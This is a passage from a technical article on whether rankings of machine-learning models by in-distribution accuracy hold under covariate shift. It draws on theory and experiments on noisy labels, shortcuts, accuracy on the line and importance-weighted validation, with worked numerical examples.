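Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version. The inputs split into signal coordinates and nuisance coordinates, and some linear classifier that uses only the signal coordinates is always right. The shift adds a random vector δ to each input, with zeros in all the signal coordinates. The label still follows from the signal, so this is a covariate shift. Let β be the trained classifier and K the number of nuisance features to which it gives a non-zero coefficient. The theorem has three conditions:

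- The K nuisance coefficients all have absolute values between w and W.
- The shift works against the classifier. On average it changes the score by at most −δ₀ times the sum of the absolute nuisance coefficients, for some δ₀ > 0.
- The inputs that the classifier labels positive have small scores, of at most S, where S is no more than Kwδ₀.

If the components of δ are independent and each has a spread of at most s (its standard deviation, if it is normal), then every input that the classifier labels positive changes sign under the shift with probability at least 1 − exp(−Γ), where

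Γ = K(wδ₀ − S/K)² / (2s²W²)

The nuisance features lower the score by at least Kwδ₀ on average, which grows in proportion to K. The random part of the change grows only with √K, so with enough nuisance features the decrease almost always outweighs the original score. With w = 0.05, W = 0.1, δ₀ = s = 0.25 and S = 1, the probability that this happens is at least 39% for K = 100 and more than 99.9% for K = 200.

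Sanyal and colleagues relax the last two conditions in a corollary. If only some inputs have small scores, the bound applies to that share, and the shift may be a mixture that pushes some inputs up and others down. In their simulations, the share of positively classified inputs whose scores lay below the theoretical limit was very close to the OOD error.

The theorem covers only one trained classifier, so it does not by itself prove a reversal. A reversal requires some candidates to have larger or more numerous nuisance coefficients than others while doing at least as well on P. Sanyal and colleagues give a partial reason to expect large coefficients. They prove that, in a model with one signal feature, wrong labels force the smallest-norm interpolator to have at least one sizeable nuisance coefficient. The theorem needs a lower bound on the size of every non-zero nuisance coefficient, and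 for this they rely on simulations.

### Why more data can make it worse

Sanyal and colleagues simulated data with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features. They trained logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty on data sets of different sizes, with either clean labels or 20% of the training labels flipped. ID accuracy rose with the size of the training set in both cases. OOD accuracy also rose when the labels were clean, but it fell when some were flipped, which reversed the ranking of the models.

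As the training set grows, the classifier estimates the signal coefficient better, which helps on both distributions. But the number of wrong labels also grows, even though their share stays the same, and the classifier fits them by using more nuisance features with larger coefficients. These coefficients add a little noise on P, but their effects accumulate on Q. The harm from additional data therefore comes from the wrong labels, whereas the ridge model discussed earlier did worse on Q because the best penalty for P fell too far.

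The simulations apply only to a limited extent because Sanyal and colleagues set the shift separately for each trained classifier, moving every nuisance feature by 0.25 against the sign of its coefficient. Each candidate thus faces the Q most harmful to it, whereas a developer compares candidates on a single Q. They also varied the angle between the shift and this worst direction. ID and OOD accuracy were inversely related for angles below 45°, and the relation became positive as the angle approached 90°. In high dimensions, a random shift is almost always at close to 90° to the worst direction. For the ranking to reverse across many models on one Q, something must therefore make them all err in a similar direction.

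### Coloured digits and satellite images

In image data, a shortcut can supply that common direction. Sanyal and colleagues first used a version of MNIST labelled by whether each digit is below 5. They flipped some of the labels and coloured the digits so that colour correlated with the label. They then trained three-layer networks, 16 to 2,048 units wide, until the networks fitted every training label. The test images had correct labels and a weaker correlation between colour and label. When few labels were flipped, networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy, but the relation became negative when many were flipped.

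If the colour follows the label after flipping, as the description suggests, it carries information about which labels were flipped, which the digit's shape does not. The link between colour and label changes between training and test, so in that case the shift is not a pure covariate shift.

The larger experiment used satellite images from FMoW, a dataset in which the label is the type of building or land use. Sanyal and colleagues kept five labels and linked them to world regions, so that 90% of the training images followed a fixed pairing of region and label. They then corrupted labels with probability 0.5. The OOD test set was the dataset's original one, which consists of images taken at a later date. They fine-tuned about 400 networks of five architectures, with different widths, learning rates and weight decays (weight decay is a penalty much like ridge). The results depended on the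 labels and on how closely the networks fitted them:

| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Exact | Positive |
| Half corrupted | Exact | Negative |
| Half corrupted | Not exact | Positive, but weaker |
| Half corrupted, no link between region and label | Exact fit not specified | Close to zero |

The networks in the third row stopped training early, had stronger regularisation or were narrower. The negative relation therefore appeared only when noisy labels, exact fitting and a shortcut were all present. Corrupting half the labels is a lot, and the experiment does not show how the relation changes at lower shares on satellite images. The results on coloured digits suggest that the relation weakens gradually before it turns negative.

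*CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests standard image classifiers under gradually increasing nuisance shifts, reports that ID and OOD accuracy remain correlated. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) instead starts from the negative relation that Sanyal and colleagues found, and aims to make existing training methods for shifted data work when some training labels are wrong.

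### Two effects of a penalty

In the hospital example with a drug dose, a larger ridge penalty helped on Q because two errors happened to offset each other. In the experiments of Sanyal and colleagues, regularisation instead helps by keeping the model from fitting wrong labels with nuisance features, which usually helps on P as well. In their simulations, both ID and OOD accuracy rose with the strength of the penalty, but a large training set with wrong labels still gave lower OOD accuracy than a small one at every strength they tried.

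A penalty can also make a model rely on a nuisance feature. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies well-specified ridge regression in which the nuisance features are correlated with the ones that matter, as a blue background is with boats. Bombari and Mondelli measure reliance by replacing the features that matter with those of an unrelated example, such as a truck on the boat's blue background, and checking whether the prediction still correlates with the original label. Without a penalty, this reliance is zero on average. A ridge penalty creates reliance because splitting an effect between two correlated inputs gives a smaller sum of squared coefficients than assigning it all to one. They prove that, given enough data, the best penalty for P lies in a range where a larger penalty still increases reliance.

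They also show that reliance sets a lower limit on the error when the two kinds of feature become independent. This might suggest that the best penalty for P is too large for Q, but it need not be. Take one input with a true coefficient of 1 and a nuisance input with a true coefficient of 0, both with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.9 on P and 0 on Q. With σ²/n = 0.05 and many more examples than inputs, the formulas for shared directions give:

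| λ | Nuisance coefficient, average | Nuisance coefficient, standard deviation | E_P | E_Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.100 | 0.526 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.073 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.176 | 0.488 |

The penalty of 0.1 is best on both distributions, although it makes the model rely on the nuisance input. Without a penalty, the nuisance coefficient is right on average but varies widely between training sets, because the model fits label noise with the difference between the two inputs. The penalty of 0.1 removes most of that variation, which lowers the error by more than the systematic reliance raises it. The same penalty would be best if the correlation on Q were −0.9, since both directions have equally strong signals. The order of the other two penalties reverses, with λ = 0 better than λ = 1 on P and worse on Q.

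A wide random-feature model can still rely on nuisance features without an explicit penalty, because its nonlinear function itself acts as a ridge penalty. Bombari and Mondelli also trained two-layer neural networks on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks, and the networks still relied on colour and background with almost no penalty.

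## Do real models keep their ordering under shift?

Trained models often keep their order. When researchers rebuild a test set or collect the same kind of image in a new place, the model with the higher ID accuracy usually has the higher OOD accuracy too. Exceptions are common when the models have similar ID accuracy, or when the shift breaks a shortcut the models rely on.

No real dataset isolates covariate shift. New images usually come with new labellers, who may distinguish between two classes differently, so the relation between image and label can change too. A second hospital may stain tissue samples differently, and its pathologists may also differ in which samples they call tumours. Networks also learn their own features, so there is no fixed Σ_P or β* to put into the formulas. Experiments on real data therefore test the theory only loosely, but they show directly how the models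 people train behave under shift.

### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship between models' accuracies on the original and rebuilt test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Other researchers then rebuilt the test sets of MNIST and of SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark, and found the same pattern. To test how widely it holds, Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from logistic regression, nearest neighbours and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers. They measured each model's accuracy on fresh data from P and on shifted data, and fitted a line to the accuracies on the probit scale.

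The fit statistic R² is the share of the variation in OOD scores that the line accounts for. It does not directly measure how often two models swap places, but we can estimate this if the models' scores on P and Q are jointly normal with correlation r. For two randomly chosen models, the difference between their scores on P and the difference between their scores on Q then also have correlation r. The models swap places when these differences have opposite signs, which happens with probability arccos(r)/π by the angle argument used earlier for linear classifiers.

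| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² | Pairs that would swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set | 1,060 | 0.997 | 1.7% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set | 219 | 0.996 | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 | 3.2% |
| FMoW, satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 | 4.0% |
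| YCB-Objects, rendered objects whose pose the model estimates | New lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 | 5.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with changed brightness | 519 | 0.940 | 7.9% |
| iWildCam, wildlife photos, fine-tuned models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 | 11% |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 | 24% |

For most of these shifts, ID accuracy puts nearly all pairs in the right order.

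The high R² values depend on the models covering a wide range of accuracies, from logistic regression to the best networks, so that the scatter around the line is small by comparison. Developers usually choose among models that are closer in accuracy. If the satellite-image models had the same scatter but their ID scores were spread only a quarter as widely, R² would fall from 0.984 to about 0.79, and 15% of pairs would swap order.

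Miller and colleagues also varied one thing at a time on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. They changed each model type's size, regularisation and optimiser settings, tested networks after every epoch (a pass through the training data), and trained on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the data. Each kind of variation moved the models along the same line, with an R² of 0.99. They found the same on four other shifts, including fog and the satellite images. Similarly, in the high-dimensional theory for linear models, changing the penalty or the sample size moves a model along a single curve.

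Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra proposed a different explanation in 2020, which LeJeune and colleagues summarise. An approximate line appears if accurate models are right on most of the inputs that less accurate models get right. If the better model were right on all of those inputs, no covariate shift could put the weaker one ahead, because the shift changes only how often each input occurs. Real models only come close to this, so some shifts can still reverse their order.

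### Weaker cases

Models scatter much more widely under some shifts. CIFAR-10-C applies 19 kinds of artificial corruption to the CIFAR-10 test set, and independent Gaussian noise gave one of the worst fits. By the formula above, the earlier R² values imply that about 27% of model pairs would swap order under this noise, compared with 8.5% under noise with the same covariance as the images. The same corruptions gave closer linear fits on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and Miller and colleagues did not explain why.

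Camelyon17 is the most troubling case because hospitals encounter this kind of shift. The task is to decide whether a small patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the OOD patches come from a hospital that contributed no training data. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the variation. Strong data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, reduced but did not eliminate it.

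Miller and colleagues suspected that similar images contributed to the scatter in OOD accuracy, since patches from one slide or one hospital look alike. To test this on CIFAR-10, they replaced either the training set or the test set with many altered copies of a few images. Replacing the test set increased the scatter much more. A large test set from a single hospital may therefore behave like a small one, and the wide range of accuracies on it may partly reflect which hospital the dataset's makers held out.

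Pretraining can also put models on a different line. On CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, networks that started from ImageNet weights and then trained on P fell on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On the wildlife photos they fell on a different line, and the strength of weight decay during fine-tuning also changed the relation. Miller and colleagues conjecture that pretraining on ImageNet helps networks handle varied camera angles, which matters for the wildlife photos but not for the satellite images, all taken from directly overhead.

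ImageNet networks that classified CIFAR-10 images without any further training also did not lie on the line. Their ID and OOD accuracies were closer together than those of the models trained on CIFAR-10, but still not equal. This suggests that part of the usual fall in accuracy comes from fitting P closely, and part from CIFAR-10.2 being harder. A pretrained network and one trained from scratch may therefore lie on different lines, in which case a small ID lead is weak evidence of higher OOD accuracy. In these experiments, the fine-tuned networks were more accurate on both distributions.

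### Detectors and digits

Miller and colleagues mostly measured accuracy, whereas the strictest theoretical condition, γ = κ, concerns squared error. LeJeune and colleagues measured squared error for 13 object detectors, scoring the boxes they drew around people in COCO 2017 and VOC 2012. The detectors' errors on the two datasets lay close to a line, and all 13 did worse on VOC 2012.

LeJeune and colleagues use a feature overlap of 0.855 to explain the line, but they computed it only from people whom all 13 detectors had found, so it describes the easier cases. The family is small, and five of its members are different sizes of one design, YOLOv5, so the line is better evidence about large gaps between detectors than about close competitors. The shift may also include a change in labelling, if the makers of the two datasets drew boxes differently.

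The digit experiment comes closer to a pure covariate shift, because whether a digit is odd or even does not depend on who wrote it. LeJeune and colleagues trained seven architectures on MNIST eight times each and tested them on ARDIS, whose digits come from Swedish church records. They tested each model when its validation accuracy first reached 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and again after 20 epochs.

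A good fit to the theoretical curve is weak evidence that the theory describes the mechanism, because the curve has two free constants, μ and κ/γ, and with about six points per architecture, many rising curves would fit as well. In several networks, ARDIS accuracy fell when MNIST accuracy was about 90%, which counts against a single rising curve.

### Falling trends inside a rising one

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) returned to Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* and compared much more similar models. They took ten DenseNet-121 networks that the dataset's makers had trained from different random seeds. For each network, they froze every layer except the last and retrained that layer with ten new seeds for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 classifiers in total.

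For nearly all of the ten networks, OOD accuracy fell as further training epochs raised ID accuracy. The ID accuracies differed so little that the trend was visible only on close inspection. To get a wider range, Teney and colleagues trained about 24,000 more classifiers in groups of 24, adding a penalty that pushed the classifiers in each group to rely on different features. Among these, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, so the best classifier for the new hospital was not the best one for the old hospitals.

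Few developers would train classifiers with such a penalty, so the shape of the wider pattern may not matter in practice. The falling trend among ordinary classifiers matters more, because developers routinely choose how many epochs to train.

Teney and colleagues then showed how a study can miss the inverse trend. They kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together. The points formed a vertical strip because the networks had nearly equal ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues had seen this pattern, and no inverse trend on any dataset, in the large fine-tuning study mentioned earlier. Teney and colleagues also criticise studies that tune every method for ID accuracy before comparing OOD results. If all the selected models score between 98% and 99% on P, the range of ID accuracy is too narrow to show a trade-off.

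A rising line across networks and a falling one within each network are compatible. Suppose a developer trains three networks and saves each of them after five and ten epochs:

| Network | Epochs | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| A | 10 | 81% | 68% |
| B | 5 | 88% | 78% |
| B | 10 | 89% | 76% |
| C | 5 | 95% | 86% |
| C | 10 | 96% | 84% |

Across the six models, ID and OOD accuracy have a correlation of 0.97, but within each network, the version with higher ID accuracy has lower OOD accuracy. Selecting the model with the highest ID accuracy therefore gives the right network, C, but the wrong training length, ten epochs, and OOD accuracy is two points lower than with C's other version.

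Teney and colleagues looked for inverse trends on five more datasets. They trained standard architectures with several common methods and ten seeds, recording every epoch, and found inverse trends to varying degrees on four of the five datasets. The clearest were on waterbirds, in which the background is a shortcut to the type of bird, and on WildTime-arXiv, a collection of scientific papers from successive years. On both, the epoch with the best ID accuracy was a poor choice for OOD accuracy. They say it is difficult to estimate how common such cases are. Sanyal and colleagues later produced inverse trends using wrong training labels.

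Teney and colleagues explain the pattern with a linear model in which some inputs cause the outcome and others reflect it. For example, let y = x₁ + ε, where x₁ and ε both have variance 1. A second input, x₂, equals y plus noise with variance 0.25 on P. The best model on P is then 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂. The alternative is to ignore x₂ and use x₁ as the prediction of y.

| Relation of x₂ to the outcome | Risk with x₂ | Risk without x₂ |
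|---|---|---|
| y plus noise of variance 0.25 (P) | 0.20 | 1 |
| y plus noise of variance 1 | 0.68 | 1 |
| y plus noise of variance 1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| y plus noise of variance 9 | 5.80 | 1 |
| −y plus noise of variance 0.25 | 5.96 | 1 |

Teney and colleagues prove that, if the relation changes enough, adding such an input always lowers the risk on P and raises it on Q. They use "OOD" to mean covariate shift, but their example is not covariate shift in the sense used here, because the best prediction for the same inputs changes from 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ to 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ when the noise in x₂ grows to variance 9. The ranking of two models reverses in much the same way in the earlier hospital example, where the number of tests stood in for severity of illness.

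### Which shifts do benchmarks contain?

Inverse trends seem rare on popular benchmarks. This may be because models seldom rely on harmful shortcuts, or because the benchmarks seldom contain shifts that make shortcuts harmful. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold.

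*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al.) states the main condition in words. Either the correlation between the shortcut and the label must reverse on Q, or the shortcut's signal must become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. The last two rows of the table above satisfy this condition, but the row with noise variance 1 does not. In that row, the shortcut is less useful than on P, but the model that uses it still performs better. On a benchmark with that shift, models would score higher by using x₂, and ID and OOD performance would improve together.

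Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call such benchmarks misspecified, meaning that they do not test what their makers intended, not that a model class omits the true relation. They checked datasets in DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections for testing models under shift, and found that most still show accuracy on the line.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives an example of the failure it warns about. A model learned to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. The model could therefore miss the condition in new patients without a tube. Stanford HAI reports three recommendations from the research: preferring benchmarks that do not show accuracy on the line, not averaging results across datasets, and reconsidering the criteria for choosing models.

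A linear relationship between ID and OOD performance on these benchmarks does not show that models are free of shortcuts, since mild shifts preserve it even when models rely heavily on shortcuts. The relationship may still hold in deployment, though. A developer whose shift resembles the second row of the table should choose by ID performance, which favors the model with the shortcut.

A missing line is also weak evidence that the conditions hold. They imply that the line disappears, but it can disappear for other reasons, such as Gaussian noise on every pixel or a test set with few independent images. If researchers pick benchmarks because they lack the line, we can't use the number of such benchmarks to estimate how often models swap places in practice.

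### Subsets found by search

Models with higher ID accuracy can do better on an OOD test set as a whole but worse on some of the images in it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method called OODSelect to find such images. They trained hundreds or thousands of varied models for each dataset and recorded which OOD examples each model got right. The method gives every example a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimize the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples, for a given number of examples.

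The table gives the largest subset for which the correlation was about −0.3 or lower:

| Dataset | Models | OOD examples | Largest inverse subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, any finding or none | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments, toxic or not | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, everyday objects | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
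| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife photos | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, objects in different art styles | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the full OOD set and −0.60 over the selected 55,000 images. On the Terra Incognita wildlife photos, it was 0.89 over all the photos and −0.77 over a selected 1,000. The selected wildlife photos include infrared shots and animals behind obstacles, while the rest look more like the training photos, such as a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight.

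With only two models, a search of this kind could find a reversal almost anywhere. Suppose the better model is right on 700 of 1,000 shifted images and the weaker one is right on 600, including 100 that the better model gets wrong. Then there are 200 images that only the better model gets right. If we drop 101 of these, the weaker model is right on 600 of the remaining 899 images and the better model on 599. The order reverses on a subset with about 90% of the test set, even though nothing about the models is unusual.

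Finding one subset that reverses the trend across thousands of models is much harder. To avoid finding one by chance, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues chose the subsets with one group of models and measured the final correlations on another. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had correlations near zero, so the inverse subsets are not simply the hardest examples. The small result for PACS shows that the search does not always succeed.

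The subsets still overstate the problem for a developer whose inputs resemble the full test set. The search removes the images that best separate strong models from weak ones, but those images would be present in deployment. The 77% figure means that selectively removing 23% of the X-rays was enough to reverse the trend. For patients like those in the whole collection, ID accuracy remained a good guide to how the models ranked.

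They matter more to a hospital with an unusual mix of patients. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report that a finding labelled "Pleural Other" appears in 61% of the full OOD set and 68% of the selected images, which implies that it appears in about 38% of the images left out. A clinic that mostly treats pleural disease, which affects the lining of the lungs, might see a mix similar to that of the selected images.

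However, the selected images are not strictly a covariate-shifted version of the full set, because the search selects on whether models are right, which depends on the label as well as the image. Among similar images, it favours those whose labels the better models get wrong. Mislabelled images have this property, because a better model more often gives the true answer, which the test counts as an error. The comparison with the most misclassified examples partly checks for this. The pattern also holds for new models not used in the search, but this does not show that it would hold for new images of the same kind.

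### What a changed order costs

Nagarsekar and colleagues trained pools of 48 networks that differ in width, depth, learning rate and regularisation. Their results show how much a developer loses by choosing a network by its performance on P. They drew new pools 20 or 30 times per task, and the figures below exclude networks in which most units had stopped responding to any input.

Their rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.77 on molecules don't all compare ID validation with OOD deployment. The figures include random splits, which have no shift, and standard splits in which the validation molecules are as unfamiliar as the test molecules. To compare ID validation with OOD deployment, they built a split for lipophilicity, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, and kept every molecule with an unfamiliar core structure for the test set. They expected validation to fail there, but the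 rank correlation was 0.72.

| Task and shift | Rank correlation | Error, best on validation | Error, random choice | Error, best in pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipophilicity, new core structures | 0.72 | 0.495 | 0.535 | 0.477 |
| Drug response, new drugs | 0.19 | 0.709 | 0.730 | 0.667 |
| Amylase protein, mutations at new positions | 0.01 | 2.58 | 2.51 | 1.47 |
| Hydrophobic Core protein, fitter variants | −0.10 | 22.9 | 23.0 | 20.6 |

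The errors are median squared errors. On the lipophilicity task, choosing by validation captured about 70% of the possible improvement over a random choice. For unseen drugs it captured about a third, and on the two proteins it captured almost none or did worse than a random choice.

The drug-response result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that covariate shift alone usually preserves the order. A cell line's response to a drug does not depend on whether the drug was in the training data, so this shift is close to a pure covariate shift, yet the order is mostly lost. However, the networks' inputs only summarize the drug's structure and the cell's gene activity, so part of the relation between inputs and response may change with the drugs, as it does when a model lacks an input that matters.

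Nagarsekar and colleagues also increased the strength of a shift step by step on two molecular datasets. On Caco2, which measures how easily a drug passes through a layer of gut cells, the rank correlation fell from 0.52 with no shift to 0.40 with the strongest, while the error of the network selected on validation data more than doubled, from 0.354 to 0.834. On lipophilicity, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.64 and the error rose by about half. Since the correlation on Caco2 was only 0.52 even without a shift, a value well below 1 need not be caused by the shift, because a finite validation set gives an imprecise ranking of similar networks.

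In another experiment on the drug-response data, the researchers moved the examples that all the networks found difficult into the test set and the easier ones into validation. They expected this to break the ranking, but the rank correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.83 in one run and 0.71 in another. All the networks struggled with roughly the same examples, so moving those examples raised every network's error by a similar amount. The experiment used the networks' own errors to choose the split and covered only two runs, so it shows that a harder test set can leave the order largely intact, but not how often this happens.

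On Hydrophobic Core, the best network for deployment differed consistently from the one chosen by validation. It had twice the learning rate, four times the width and less regularisation, with slightly lower weight decay and a dropout rate 0.22 lower, in a search over dropout rates from 0 to 0.5. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. The molecular tasks showed no such systematic difference. On Amylase, the best network typically had half the width of the chosen one and a dropout rate 0.11 higher, although only about 11 of the 48 networks there remained after inactive ones were removed.

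Developers therefore cannot correct for a shift simply by always regularising more, or always less, than is best on validation data. This holds for trained networks as it does for ridge regression, where the best penalty for Q can be larger or smaller than the best penalty for P. The results for trained networks also limit how far we can generalise from what Miller and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, where changes in regularisation only moved models along the line.

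## How can the ordering be checked or corrected before deployment?

A larger penalty helps under some shifts and hurts under others, so a developer needs evidence about the particular shift to check or correct a ranking. The options depend on whether the developer has only training data, also has unlabelled inputs from Q, or has a few outcomes from Q.

### Training data only

Training data can show how far the mix of inputs would have to change to reverse a ranking, although no signal from training data can always identify the best model for Q. Suppose patients under 65 make up 80% of the first hospital's held-out records. Model A's average squared error is 0.3 lower than model B's for these patients and 0.2 higher for older ones, so A leads by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.20 overall. If the patients within each age group are alike at both hospitals, A stays ahead until older patients make up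 more than 60% of patients. If A did better in both groups, no change in the age mix could put B ahead.

This check covers only the groups that the developer thinks to compare, and only inputs that occur in the training data. In experiments on prediction intervals, Lawal and colleagues found that gains from tuning on training data carried over to mild shifts but not to hard ones. They tuned eight methods and compared the tuned settings with the defaults. They usually created the mild shifts by making examples less likely to enter the training set as one variable, such as outdoor temperature, increased, so the training and test inputs still overlapped. The rank correlation between improvements on validation and test data was 0.33 without a shift and 0.40 under mild shifts. The tuned settings beat the defaults in 59% of cases without a shift, 58% under mild shifts and 49% under hard ones.

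Tuning was therefore about as useful under mild shifts as on fresh data from P, but under hard shifts it could help or hurt a great deal. For one method based on Gaussian processes, tuning made the interval score 419% worse on ships travelling faster than any in the training data, and 60% better on buildings with more glazing than any in the training data.

### Estimating c and C

With unlabelled inputs from Q, a developer can estimate both covariance matrices and use them to estimate the extreme variance ratios c and C. The estimated c/C determines how large a predictor's lead on P must be to guarantee that it also leads on Q.

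This works well with few features and poorly with many. Suppose P and Q are the same Gaussian distribution, so that c and C are both exactly 1, and the developer has 10,000 inputs from each. Random matrix theory gives the approximate estimates:

| Features | Estimated c | Estimated C | Estimated c/C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.39 | 2.55 | 0.15 |
| 5,000 | 0.07 | 13.9 | 0.005 |

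With 1,000 features, the check requires more than a sixfold lead even though there is no shift. The smallest and largest ratios come from the directions where sampling error is most extreme, so the estimates are conservative on average. If there are fewer training inputs than features, the sample has no variance in some direction and the estimate of C is infinite.

A developer who has two particular linear predictors in mind can avoid this worst-case check. If the model is well-specified, the formula for excess risk gives

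E_Q(A) − E_Q(B) = (β_A − β_B)ᵀ Σ_Q (β_A + β_B − 2β*)

Only β* is unknown, and least squares on held-out training data can estimate it. In the age-and-weight example, the shift to Q₂ has variance ratios of 1/4 and 4, so the guarantee would require a sixteenfold lead. The formula gives a difference of 0.91 in B's favour, the reversal found earlier. With 100 held-out patients, noise variance 1 and a known Σ_Q, the estimated difference has a standard deviation of 0.40, so the developer would probably notice the reversal before deployment. The method fails for directions in which the inputs never vary on P, because least squares cannot estimate β* there.

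### Importance-weighted validation

Importance-weighted validation doesn't need a linear or well-specified model. It uses held-out data from P but gives more weight to examples that are common on Q:

1. Estimate the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x) at each held-out example. One way is to train a classifier to tell training inputs from target inputs. If there are equal numbers of each, an input that the classifier assigns to Q with probability 80% gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.
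2. Multiply each candidate's loss on each example by that example's weight.
3. Average the weighted losses and choose the candidate with the lowest average.

To see why this estimates R_Q, write L(x) for a predictor's expected loss at input x. Covariate shift leaves L(x) unchanged, so

R_Q = ∫ q(x) L(x) dx = ∫ p(x) · (q(x)/p(x)) · L(x) dx

The last expression is the average of w(x)L(x) over P. As Zhang and colleagues note, the weighted average is therefore an unbiased estimate of R_Q for any fixed predictor when the density ratio is known. This also requires P to cover every input that can occur under Q.

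In the example with two age groups, suppose 70% of the second hospital's patients are 65 or older. Older patients get a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 and younger ones get 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. A's weighted lead is 0.8 × 0.375 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 3.5 × 0.2 = −0.05, so B is the better choice at that hospital.

### What the weights cost

Large weights make the estimate depend on a few examples. The effective sample size, which measures this effect, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For a large sample, it is close to n divided by the mean squared weight on P.

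Let P and Q be normal distributions with variance 1, where P has mean 0 and Q has mean δ. The weight is w(x) = exp(δx − δ²/2). Since the average of exp(2δx) over P is exp(2δ²), the mean squared weight is exp(−δ²) · exp(2δ²) = exp(δ²).

| Shift in the mean, δ | Mean squared weight | What 10,000 examples are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 7,800 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 3,700 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 180 |
| 3 | 8,103 | about 1 |

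At δ = 3, half of Q lies above 3, where the developer can expect only about 13 of the 10,000 training inputs. Small shifts also add up across dimensions. If the means of 100 independent features each move by 0.3 standard deviations, the total distance is also 3, although no single feature looks very different.

A change in spread can be worse for importance weighting than a change in the mean. If a centred normal input has twice the variance on Q that it has on P, the mean squared weight is infinite. Such a shift cannot reverse the ranking of linear models with one coefficient and no intercept, so the weights add noise to a comparison that could be made on P alone.

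*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* addresses this unbounded variance for neural networks, partly by using a control variate, a quantity with a known average that helps cancel sampling error. The weights can serve as the control variate because their true average on P is 1. If they average 1.2 in the sample, the sample contains too many heavily weighted examples, and the developer can adjust the estimate to compensate.

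The measured effective sample size can look adequate even when importance weighting cannot work. When Lawal and colleagues estimated weights on a concrete-strength dataset, the effective sample size was 38 under the mild shift and 60 under the hard one. But under the hard shift, every target sample was older than any training sample, so the true density ratio did not exist. A developer should therefore also check that the training and target inputs overlap.

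When the training and deployment distributions do overlap, the number of examples may matter more than the quality of the weights. Lawal and colleagues used weights to calibrate prediction intervals under mild shifts where they knew the true density ratio. The method failed to give a finite interval for 28% of test points with exact weights and 26% with estimated weights.

### Weight the difference, not the two risks

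Comparing two predictors requires only the weighted average of the difference between their losses on each example. Examples on which two classifiers agree contribute zero to this average, however large their weights.

Suppose two binary classifiers have error rates of 10% and 11% and disagree on 4% of inputs, and the weights for δ = 1 are unrelated to where the errors occur. If the developer estimates each error rate from a separate set of 10,000 examples, the one-point gap has a standard error of 0.74 points. If the developer evaluates both classifiers on the same 10,000 examples and uses paired differences, the standard error is 0.33 points, about a third of the gap.

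### Partial weights

Developers can also reduce the variance by raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1. In the Gaussian example with δ = 2, taking the square root of each weight increases the effective sample size from 180 to 3,700. But the result estimates the risk on a distribution with mean 1, halfway between P and Q, where the candidates may rank differently than on Q.

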